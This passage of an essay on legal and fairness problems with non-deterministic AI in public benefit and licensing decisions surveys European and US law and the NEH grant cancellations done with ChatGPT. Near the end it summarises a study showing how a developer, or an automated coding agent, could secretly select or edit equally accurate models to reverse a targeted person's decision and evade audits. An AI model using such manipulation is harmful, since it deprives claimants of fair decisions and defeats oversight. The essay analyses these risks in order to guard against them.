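Pasquale would make a further exception for decisions that are both simple and unimportant, such as issuing a sport fishing licence online, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. This exception would not cover a decision about a pensioner's rent, and he thinks the decisions that are simple and unimportant enough are relatively rare.

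### Human officials disagree too

If the possibility of a different result were enough to defeat a justification, it would also defeat many decisions that people make without software. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared US officials in the same place who decided asylum claims by applicants of the same nationality. In Miami's immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. The claims were not identical, but their differences are unlikely to explain gaps that large. Judges can also reach different decisions on identical facts, as they did in the car accident experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-5.

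For a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami, the assignment of a judge affected the outcome as much as any random number in an algorithm could. Yet few lawyers would say that every asylum decision in that court was unjustified.

Some scholars argue that people are black boxes too, since nobody can trace a decision through the brain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that the law has only ever required motivating reasons, not a trace of that kind. For example, a judge who disbelieves an applicant can say which part of the story she found implausible, so that a lawyer can challenge that finding. They accept that officials sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but they distinguish one faulty explanation from a general inability to explain. Their reply depends on people usually knowing why they act as they do. Sarid and Ben-Zvi treat this as the basis of ordinary human interaction and do not try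 to prove it.

Cooper and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a decision. They concede that similar cases can end differently before different judges, or even before the same judge. But people in the legal system must explain and answer for their decisions and submit to cross-examination, which helps to remove arbitrary results over time. The law treats such variation as a fault to correct, whereas machine learning relies on randomness to work.

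This describes what the law aims at more convincingly than it describes what happened in Miami. Both judges could give reasons, but there was still a gap between 5% and 88%. Each decision might have looked sensible by itself. Researchers had to study the pattern of decisions to find the disparity, as Ferrari Zumbini recommends for software.

The record of human decision-making therefore shows that a decision can be justified even if the same process could have produced a different one. That record does not justify sending a letter whose grounds nobody has considered, and few people who know the asylum figures regard them as a standard for new systems to meet.

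One advantage of software is that a council can quickly and cheaply run the same claim through a model ten times with no memory of earlier runs, whereas an officer would remember her first decision. The council can then know, before writing to the retired man, that the system sometimes grants his claim and sometimes refuses it. With those conflicting outputs on file, it has no excuse for sending him a confident refusal, unlike an officer who has no idea that her colleague would have paid him.

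### When one system decides everywhere

The philosophers Creel and Hellman, who write mainly about employers and lenders, think that arbitrariness alone does not make a decision morally wrong. In their view, a job applicant has no general right to a sensible decision, so an employer does not wrong her merely by rejecting her for a silly reason. They think the moral problem arises when many employers use the same system, or different systems trained on the same data, because the same flaw can then exclude her from most of the jobs she applies for.

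Suppose equally accurate models each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular job applicant. If ten employers used ten independent models, the chance that all of them would reject her is $0.3^{10}$, or about 1 in 170,000. If all ten shared one model, the chance would be 30%.

Only part of this argument applies to public authorities. Creel and Hellman make an exception where some other right entitles a person to a non-arbitrary decision. The retired man has such a right because the regulations entitle him to benefit if he meets the conditions, so a single arbitrary refusal can wrong him. He also cannot claim for the same flat from a second council, so one system can deny him the benefit altogether. Scale makes his position worse if the same model handles his other benefits, because one error about his circumstances could then cost him several payments.

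Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among several equally good models. No one would then lose every opportunity because of one model's flaw, and everyone selected would have been recommended by at least one good model. That may suit a group of employers. But random choice would recreate the retired man's complaint for an authority that owes people equal treatment and reasons, since two people with identical claims could receive opposite answers only because different models were drawn.

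Creel and Hellman also say that even an algorithm with some randomness is reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". Cooper and colleagues take this to mean that people can still use probability theory to predict its overall behaviour. They reply that people cannot do this for the variation that hardware and software add during training. Such variation follows no systematic pattern. It is a different kind of arbitrariness from repeated exclusion, and it can harm people even if only one authority uses the model.

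The two concerns call for opposite remedies. If every council used the same repeatable system, identical claimants would get identical answers, but the same people would suffer its mistakes everywhere. Giving each council its own model would spread the mistakes across different people, although a claimant's result could then depend on where they lived. Cooper and colleagues' method avoids some of this conflict by combining many models and giving no answer about a person when the models disagree too much. This prevents arbitrary outputs from becoming decisions, but leaves officials with more cases to examine themselves.

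### Open and hidden lotteries

Chance can be a fair way to decide. A council that draws lots for the last school place can truthfully tell the losing parents that the children had equal claims and that it followed a published rule. These reasons justify holding the draw, but the council would have to invent any reason for preferring the child who won.

A hidden draw inside a benefits system has none of these merits. The council can pay every tenant who qualifies, so the retired man is not competing with anyone, unlike the children, whom the school cannot both admit. Nobody has compared his claim with another and found them equal. His odds depend on the temperature setting and the wording of the prompt, which no one chose as a fair way of dividing money between claimants. An official who dislikes the first result can also run the system again, whereas an independent person at a school draw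 would notice a second attempt.

Someone might defend a weighted draw for doubtful claims. If 70 out of every 100 claims like the man's should fail, the council could refuse each one with a probability of 70%, so that a weak claim would keep some chance of success. The results would compare with a flat refusal as follows:

| Policy for 100 such claims | Right decisions | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid |
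|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Draw with a 70% chance of refusal | 58 | 21 | 21 |

The draw spares nine people a wrongful refusal, but it makes 12 more mistakes overall. A council might accept this if it cared much more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful payments, but it would do better to ask for the bank statements. The example also assumes that the council knows how many such claims should fail, which it cannot learn from the proportion of runs that end in refusal.

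Telling people about the draw would remove the deception without making the draw lawful. Suppose the council wrote to tell the man that its software had a 70% chance of refusing his claim and had refused it. The letter would be accurate, and in one respect more respectful than an explanation about his arrears that had played no part in the decision. But the regulations require the council to decide whether his tenancy is on a commercial basis, and they do not let it decide by drawing lots, so he would have an excellent ground of appeal.

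## What do laws and courts require of such systems?

The retired man could win that appeal under ordinary housing benefit law, whatever software the council had used. Legislators and judges in many countries have also made rules specifically for automated decisions. Most of these rules address opacity, because their makers worried that nobody could see how a system reached its answer. Few address the possibility that the same system, or an equally good one, would have produced a different answer.

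### Limits on which systems may decide

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor room for judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters send licence-fee notices that no official has looked at, provided the notices leave nothing to discretion or judgement.

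Section 35a limits automation according to how much freedom the law leaves the decision-maker, whatever type of software is used. It would stop a program from choosing between fining a fruit seller and closing his shop, even if the program always chose the same measure. It would give the retired man's claim less protection, because German courts usually treat a vague term such as "commercial basis" as having one correct application, which leaves an official no room for judgement in applying it. If England had the same rule and Parliament permitted automation, a council could leave his claim to a classifier, although equally accurate classifiers might disagree about him. The German rule therefore does not exclude software from cases with one lawful answer, even when the software cannot reliably find that answer.

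Finland also restricts how the software works. Its 2023 amendment to the law on administrative procedure, *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (Finlex, 2023), covers decisions that close a case without anyone reviewing and approving them. According to government slides on the state's project portal, Hankeikkuna (2023), an authority may decide automatically only if the matter needs no case-by-case discretion and the system follows processing rules that people have defined. The authority must tell the person that the decision was automated, and the person must be able to ask for a reconsideration. The text adopted by the Parliament of Finland defines processing rules as rules a natural person has drawn up in advance. Authorities that were already deciding cases automatically had 18 months from May 2023 to bring parts of their practice into line, according to the Finnish version on Finlex.

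The Legal Register Centre's *Decisions on the use of automation*, for example, allows the Finnish agency to automatically decide a request for more time to pay a fine if the applicant is a private individual with an address in Finland, applies online, gives illness, unemployment or a poor financial situation as the reason, and asks for no more than a year.

A learned system could hardly meet the Finnish conditions, because nobody writes its rules. A program that follows rules written in advance will normally repeat its answers, so the conditions implicitly exclude most run-to-run variation from fully automated decisions. But according to the slides, the law does not restrict software that assists an official. An official could still ask a language model for a recommendation, which could change from one run to the next.

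In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), France's Conseil constitutionnel upheld a data protection law that widened the power of authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. But it ruled that an algorithm able to revise its own rules cannot be the only basis for a decision unless the authority controls and validates the changes. The law also requires the authority to master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain in detail to the person concerned how it was applied to them. The amendment that added this duty, published by the Assemblée nationale, was meant to stop authorities from deciding with algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning.

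A language model does not revise its own rules while answering claims, so the ban on self-revising algorithms would not apply even if the model sampled a different answer every time. The authority would still struggle to explain the model's outputs in the detail the law requires. The duty to control an algorithm's evolution is more useful against unannounced updates, which researchers have detected at commercial providers. A council that rents a model can hardly claim to control how it evolves if the council does not know when the provider changes it.

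Judges have also had to decide whether an automated system was exercising discretion. In two Estonian cases in December 2022, the complainants objected to software that processed notifications of planned forestry work.

According to Zußner and Wang (2026) in *Case 2*, a comparative study with contributors on 11 legal systems, the Tallinn court found that the software's task involved no discretion. The software only checked whether a notification complied with the rules, and it passed problem cases to an official. The court added that the complainants would have had a good case if the software had failed to pass on a notification that needed an official's attention.

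### Duties to explain

In Zußner and Wang's study, contributors predict how each legal system would handle the same invented dispute, often drawing on decided cases. Ms Tramp applies to her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program weighs population density, traffic, and her personal and professional circumstances, and gives a negative opinion. The authority refuses the licence because granting it "would be contrary to the public interest". It gives no other reason and refuses to let her see the program, so she challenges both refusals in court.

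Several contributors thought the refusal plainly defective. According to the Austrian, Dutch and EU answers, a bare reference to the program's opinion does not give adequate reasons. In the Chinese answer, Wang compares the refusal with a real case from Zhejiang province, where a housing bureau refused a gas business licence and stressed that liquefied gas is flammable, explosive and toxic. In 2021, the court ruled against the bureau because it had not shown that the applicant failed any legal condition. Ms Tramp's refusal similarly appeals to the public interest in general terms without addressing her own application.

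The German contributors, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, would find the refusal unlawful before reaching the question of reasons. In their view, the program weighed competing factors and so exercised discretion that section 35a reserves for people. This assumes that the authority added no judgement of its own. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, which compares the national answers, describes the procedure as only semi-automated, because the program produced an opinion and the authority issued the refusal. If that is right, section 35a might not apply.

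The contributors disagree more about what Ms Tramp should receive. Under the Austrian answer, the authority must make clear which factors led to the refusal, but it need not disclose the source code. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer doubt that the code would help her, since few people could understand it. Dutch courts require the authority to disclose, on its own initiative, the data it entered for her case and its choices and assumptions. It must supply general data, such as the complete dataset, only if she asks for it to support her appeal. In France, she could ask how far the program contributed to the decision, which data it used, and what weight each parameter had in her case.

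Italian courts have gone furthest in requiring access to source code. In 2017, a court in Rome ruled against an authority that had described its algorithm but withheld the source code. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held in 2019 that a supplier's confidentiality does not justify secrecy, because a company that provides software for public decisions accepts the transparency those decisions require. *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) quotes judgment 8472/2019, in which the Council described the choices built into such tools as "far from neutral".

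The court set out three principles in that judgment and repeated them in judgment 881/2020. Knowability means that people must be able to find out that an algorithm was used and understand how it works. Non-exclusivity requires the decision process to include a person who can check, confirm or overturn the result. Non-discrimination requires the authority to prevent biased data or methods from causing unequal treatment.

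In judgment 4857/2025, Italy's Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that only supports an official, and Law 132/2025 now confines AI in public administration to a supporting role. Support and decision are often hard to tell apart. If the officer copies a model's recommendation into the retired man's letter, she has formally decided his claim, but the recommendation may have determined the outcome.

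Spain's leading case concerns BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. The foundation Civio asked the government for information about it. In 2019, the national transparency council ordered the release of technical specifications and test results, but not the source code. Courts upheld the refusal to release the code in 2021 and 2024, citing intellectual property and the risk of attacks on linked databases. In September 2025, the Supreme Court reversed those rulings and recognised Civio's right to see the code.

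When a program applies written conditions, as BOSCO does, a reader can compare each step of its code with the law. The code of a learned system is much less informative. A language model could grant the retired man's claim in one run and refuse it in the next while using the same code.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly, holding in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Where Article 22 applies, people can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

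In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what that information must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One acceptable method would be to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

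That method assumes that the system gives the same answer each time it runs on the same facts. An authority could truthfully tell the retired man, "With a written agreement, you would have been paid", if its system always refuses him without one and always pays him with one. If the system refuses him in 70 runs out of 100 without an agreement and in 40 out of 100 with one, that statement would be false. An accurate explanation would have to give him both figures, which would show him that he might have been paid on the facts he submitted.

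### Reasons added after the decision

Once Ms Tramp sues, the authority may try to supply the reasons it left out. The contributors' answers on this point vary widely:

| Legal system | Can the authority add reasons in court? |
|---|---|
| Austria | It can argue new grounds, but these do not cure the original defect, and the court decides the application itself |
| China | No, and the court could annul the refusal |
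| European Union | Probably not, especially once the case has begun |
| Germany | In principle, but only reasons it actually had when it decided |
| Italy | Yes, in an explanatory note, but a court may still annul if the reasons differ from the original ones |
| Netherlands | Yes, and a court may annul the refusal but keep its effects |
| United Kingdom | Traditionally only to clarify existing reasons, though a court might be more flexible |
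| United States | No |

Under the Dutch approach, a court can pause the case while the authority repairs its reasoning, then annul the original refusal but still leave Ms Tramp without a licence. This avoids repeating the same dispute, but it also gives the authority less incentive to think carefully before refusing.

Anthony, who wrote the UK answer, describes a rigid approach and a pragmatic one. Under the rigid approach, an authority may clarify its reasons but not change the basis of its decision, and Ms Tramp's authority explained so little that almost anything it added would change that basis. Under the pragmatic approach, a court might let the authority explain how the program balanced the relevant factors, perhaps with help from the company that built it. The court might then hold part of the hearing without Ms Tramp to protect commercial secrets.

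The US contributors, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, expect public authorities to be held to the same standard as consumer lenders. A lender that rejects someone must state the factors its algorithm or staff actually used, and citing a low credit score is not enough. Under that standard, an official could not write a human justification for a program's output afterwards.

These answers would be harder to apply if the program were non-deterministic. Suppose the authority runs Ms Tramp's application again during the trial to find the grounds for the decision. The program might now recommend granting the licence, or recommend refusing it because of traffic when the first refusal was based on her lack of experience. Even if the second run gave the same answer, its grounds would explain only the second run. German law accepts only the true reasons for the original decision, so the authority would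 need records from the time rather than a plausible reconstruction. A rerun could serve as evidence only if the authority could show that it reproduced the original run exactly.

Successfully challenging the lack of reasons would not necessarily get Ms Tramp a licence either. A German court would uphold the refusal if the authority showed compelling legal grounds for it. The court would order the authority to grant the licence only if no other decision could be lawful. Otherwise, it would send the application back for a new decision. If the reasons were missing because the program was opaque, the contributors expect the court to forbid the authority from using the program in that new decision.

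### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them. A council that buys a benefits classifier is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act does not protect the retired man in England, but it would cover a system that assessed a similar claim in an EU country.

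Three articles matter most to someone in his position:

| Article | Duty | Who must comply | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output | Mainly providers | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Assign competent, trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is used in decisions about them | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
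| 86 | On request, explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

All three were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, legislators postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. According to the preamble to European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and the national bodies needed to supervise and assess these systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that systems already in use may get a further grace period.

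The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. But Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is postponed, and the timetable does not settle whether anyone can demand an explanation before it applies. A deployer could argue that nobody can, because no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86 and must have meant it to have some effect.

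Ms Tramp would probably get no help from Article 86, regardless of when it starts to apply. Parona, who wrote the EU answer in Zußner and Wang's study, doubts that a program for kiosk licences is high-risk. The preamble to the 2026 law supports this view, as it uses tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category.

Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even if an official made the decision with the system's help. If a claimant's answer varied between runs, what he had to be told would depend largely on what counts as explaining the system's "role". A council that had run his claim ten times and obtained seven refusals could not honestly describe that role without mentioning the three other answers. But Article 86 does not require a council to run a claim more than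 once, and a council that ran it only once would have no variation to report.

### Was the decision rational?

Courts can also examine whether a decision made sense, even if the authority followed the correct procedure. In the United States, they must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". Under this test, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem. In The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, Arvind Salem argues that an agency using an opaque model cannot know whether it has done either. Commercial models also learn from social media posts, so improper considerations such as race could influence a recommendation without anyone noticing.

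Salem's main example comes from Arkansas, which hired a company in 2016 to build an algorithm that assessed how much care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems".

Judges cannot see inside an official's mind either, so they check the agency's procedures and stated reasons. Salem doubts that this compromise suits AI. Courts have to tolerate human imperfection because agencies need people, but no agency needs a particular model. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower laws protect those who speak up. These are good reasons for caution, but Salem overstates how little an agency can learn about a model. The agency can change one fact in a file, run the file again many times, and measure the effect. That would not reveal every influence, but it could have exposed a program that treated a missing foot as a healthy one.

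Variation between outcomes supports a simpler argument than Salem's, which concerns opacity, because US courts also regard unexplained differences between similar cases as a sign of arbitrariness. If an agency refused one applicant and paid another on the same facts, it would have to justify the difference, and a random number would not justify it. However, the refused applicant would have difficulty finding the other case.

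A test applied to one result at a time can easily miss variation between results. Della Cananea discusses an invented city that gives residents' comments and transport data to a private company's language model, then adopts its plan for new bus routes unchanged. One resident finds that her stop has moved 900 metres away. In England, she would have to show that the plan was unreasonable under the Wednesbury test. In Germany, she would have to show that the plan had infringed an individual right of hers, and its rationality would be hard to attack because a complex planning problem has no single best solution. If ten runs had produced ten different but sensible plans, each would probably pass, even if nine had left her stop where it was.

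English law also complicates the case for consistency, because an authority with discretion to decide case by case may not fix in advance how it will use that discretion in every future case. A council could break this rule by letting a perfectly repeatable program choose the measure for every fruit seller. Using a program that chose at random would violate equal treatment, so the council could avoid both faults only by considering each shop's circumstances.

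### Rules that reach variation

Conticelli found that hardly any legal system objects to a particular type of algorithm. According to the national answers, legal systems object to full automation, missing reasons and secrecy, and would apply the same safeguards to a rule-based program and a learned one. The US contributors, for instance, did not expect courts to treat the two differently. This does not quite answer the question about variation, because Conticelli uses "deterministic" to mean rule-based and did not ask what a court should do about a system that gives two different answers to the same application.

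In judgment 2270 of April 2019, Italy's Council of State held that the rule in a public algorithm must provide a defined solution for every possible case, even the most unlikely. A system that chooses its answers by random sampling would fail this requirement, but one that always gives the same answer for the same input could meet it, even if rounding errors decided its closest cases.

The AI Act's nearest equivalent is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A system with steady overall accuracy could meet that standard even if its answers to borderline claims kept changing. The article would be more useful if regulators interpreted robustness to include stable answers for each person. Its wording may allow that interpretation but does not clearly require it.

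Each source of variation therefore falls under a different rule, and each rule leaves a gap:

| Source of variation | Closest rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Equal treatment | The claimant usually sees only one run |
| Choice among equally accurate models | The AI Act's accuracy requirement | All the models meet it |
| Unannounced updates | The French duty to control how an algorithm evolves | It covers only decisions based on an algorithm alone |

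The retired man's best argument is equal treatment. To make it, he would need either a neighbour with a matching claim and a different result, or a second run of his own claim. He might get the data, the weights or even the code under the duties to explain, but none of those duties clearly entitles him to have his claim run again.

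## Who makes the final choice among valid outcomes?

Suppose the retired man persuades the council to run his claim again, and this time the system recommends paying him. He would want to know who chose the earlier refusal. The final choice is the act that settles which of several available outcomes becomes the decision. Asking whose choice it is can mean asking who has legal authority to make it, who actually makes it, or who is answerable for it.

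Legal authority, judgement and accountability usually go together when people decide without software. The council has legal authority over the claim and assigns it to an officer, who reads the file and concludes that the tenancy is not commercial. Her judgement settles the outcome, and if the claimant appeals, the council must defend her conclusion before the tribunal. But if she copies a model's recommendation without opening the file, the council still has authority over the claim and must still answer to the tribunal, although nobody at the council has judged the claim.

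### An agency head who lent his name

A recent American case shows how much the three can differ. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Several recipients sued, along with the associations that represent them. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (7 May 2026), the federal judge, McMahon, reconstructed the cancellation process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

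Congress gave authority over these grants to the agency's chairperson, a post that Michael McDonald held temporarily. In March 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and the agency's staff had already rated how closely its grants were connected with DEI.

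Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

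Asking whether something relates "at all" to a vague idea makes "yes" a likely answer. ChatGPT's answer was "yes" for a museum exhibition about whaling, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It was also "yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. McMahon concluded that ethnicity explained the difference. With only one answer per project, the difference could be due to chance, but McMahon found hundreds of explanations in which race, sex or another protected trait was the only ground, and Fox defended some of them under oath.

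McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but wrote in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". McDonald, who had not known about the use of ChatGPT, later testified that he "was the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived.

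McMahon held that the government cannot treat a system's output as the work of an "independent, intervening actor". The government had argued that ChatGPT, rather than any official, was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. McMahon compared this argument to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and says, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox described those answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

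McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated freedom of speech, because the government had penalised projects for their perceived viewpoint or their association with the previous administration. They violated equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants for cancellation. DOGE also had no statutory authority to decide which grants to end. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately.

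None of the three grounds depends on whether ChatGPT would have repeated its answers. A deterministic program given the same prompt would have produced the same violations, and so would two officials working from a list of forbidden words. The ruling is therefore strong authority that officials must answer for outputs they adopt, but only weak authority against non-deterministic systems as such.

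Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, concludes that language models are tools and that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. He overstates ChatGPT's role in the case when he describes its outputs as the basis for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that lost their funding because they carried a DEI label, and the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. The remaining grants had no such label and were cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them.

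Calling ChatGPT a tool settles who must answer for the cancellations, but not who made every choice. Fox decided to search for DEI, but no official decided that it should include whaling or fine metalwork. That part of the criterion came from the model, and Fox adopted it without knowing what it was.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The appeal court is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) mentions a separate appeal by the scholarly associations about closed offices and programmes. The appeal court could still overturn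 all or part of McMahon's ruling.

### Choices made before the file arrives

Fox chose his criterion when he wrote the prompt, before ChatGPT had processed any grant. Developers of other systems also make choices that settle cases in advance. For example, the council's classifier flags the retired man's claim because the claim scores 0.62, above the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.65, the classifier would not flag it.

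A developer can calculate the threshold from a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let $c_r$ be the harm of wrongly refusing someone and $c_p$ the harm of wrongly paying someone. If the probabilities are reliable, the least harmful policy is to refuse when the probability exceeds

$$t = \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_p}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the man loses. Counting a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as the other mistake raises the threshold to 0.67, and he wins, though the facts of his tenancy are the same. The officer may never learn that someone weighed the two mistakes against each other.

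Sometimes the developer has no right to choose the threshold. English tribunals decide disputed facts by asking what is more likely than not, so a council that demanded a probability of 0.67 before refusing a claim would be applying a different standard from the tribunal's, which could be an unauthorised change to the law. The council has more freedom if it uses the threshold only to decide which claims an officer should examine closely, since that can be an ordinary management choice.

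Developers also choose an objective, the quantity that the software is designed to maximise or minimise. A program that minimises total overpayments will look for different claims from one that minimises the number of people wrongly refused. The order in which a program searches can also affect the outcome, as it did for the twins whom two commercial programs always left without school places.

In judgment 2270 of 2019, Italy's Council of State held that an authority cannot hand its discretion over to software and must exercise it when the tool is being developed. It also described the technical rule inside an algorithm as a general administrative rule made by people. The authority must therefore treat the choices made in design as its own. This approach works well for a written rule that councillors or senior officials can read and approve, but less well for a learned system, because they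 can approve the training method without knowing how the system will treat a particular tenant.

### How to pick a model that gives the answer you want

Someone who chooses between equally accurate models can deliberately choose who wins. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a company, a litigant or an automated coding agent could exploit this. In what they call soft manipulation, the developer trains many models in ordinary, defensible ways and keeps one that gives the desired answer. In hard manipulation, the developer trains one model and then edits its internal numbers.

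To test soft manipulation, the researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four well-known datasets, varying the model type, settings, data treatment and random seed. They first identified the model that an honest developer would probably have chosen after a smaller search. They counted another model as equally good if its error was no more than 1% higher. They then counted the people whose decision at least one of these equally good models reversed. They repeated the count with further requirements on accuracy, the reliability of the probabilities and the treatment of different groups.

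| Dataset | People tested | Decision reversible | Reversible with further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| US criminal defendants (COMPAS) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US home-equity credit applicants | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| US adults, classified by income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Choosing a different model from 26 equally good ones could reverse nearly half the decisions on the German applicants. This share was smaller in larger datasets, which suggests that authorities with few past cases have the most reason to worry. But four datasets cannot establish this, because outcomes may be harder to predict in some datasets than in others.

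A council could not use all these reversals at once. The figures include everyone whom at least one rival model treats differently, but the council can deploy only one model. The model that refuses the retired man may pay another claimant the council also wanted to refuse. Soft manipulation is therefore most useful to someone who cares about a single case, such as a council that wants to defend one disputed refusal in court.

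Hard manipulation can target one person more precisely. Suppose a simple scorecard adds points towards refusal for the answers to two questions, and a developer wants to make sure that the retired man loses. He has no written agreement and pays a low rent. The developer adds 10 points to each of those answers and takes 10 points from each of the opposite answers:

| Claimant | Agreement | Rent | Change in score |
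|---|---|---|---|
| The retired man | No (+10) | Low (+10) | +20 |
| Neighbour A | No (+10) | Market (−10) | 0 |
| Neighbour B | Yes (−10) | Low (+10) | 0 |

If the council tests the new scorecard on the two neighbours, it will see no change. A tenant with an agreement and a market rent would lose 20 points, which could expose the edit. But in a large model, a developer can usually cancel the side effects for everyone in the test because there are so many internal numbers to adjust. Chou and colleagues proved when this is possible. On their four datasets, a developer could reverse any person's decision in the validation data, with one exception, while keeping the model's error within the 1% margin.

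An auditor who can only send cases to a model and read its answers will not notice either kind of manipulation. An auditor who also has the training data and code can detect hard manipulation, because retraining will reproduce the unedited model. Retraining does not expose soft manipulation, because the chosen model does come from the disclosed code. To detect it, the auditor needs to know in advance which models the developer planned to try and how it planned to choose between them. The researchers examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found no sector that requires developers to register such a plan.

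They also tested Reconcile, a published procedure that uses known outcomes to correct two disagreeing models until they mostly agree. On COMPAS, both corrected models gave the manipulator's preferred answer for 31% of people, compared with 7.5% when the rival model was picked at random. This comparison exaggerates the manipulator's advantage, because a random rival often agrees with the original model from the start. Still, a procedure that assumes both models were offered in good faith gives limited protection against someone who picked one for its answer.

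Someone can steer the figures behind a policy in the same way. When the researchers estimated how much climate change had increased the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California, their best model attributed 32% of the risk to it. Equally good models gave figures from 48% down to below zero, and a negative figure would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. The further requirements narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. Whoever chose the model that produced the estimates could still lead councillors to a conclusion, even if the councillors weighed two plans honestly.

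These experiments show what someone could do, but they don't measure how often it happens. They still weaken the idea that whoever signs a decision has made it. An officer could read the output carefully, find it plausible and sign in good faith, without knowing that a supplier had rejected 50 equally accurate models that would have recommended payment. The council also cannot easily refute an accusation of manipulation without a record of how it chose its model.

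### The official and the authority

Legislators often respond by naming a person. Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 protects the decision-making power of the person using AI and keeps that person solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which AI was used. The article establishes who is answerable, but it cannot guarantee that this person's judgement decided the outcome. It could also be unfair to an official who had no say in choosing the system and could not find out how it was chosen.

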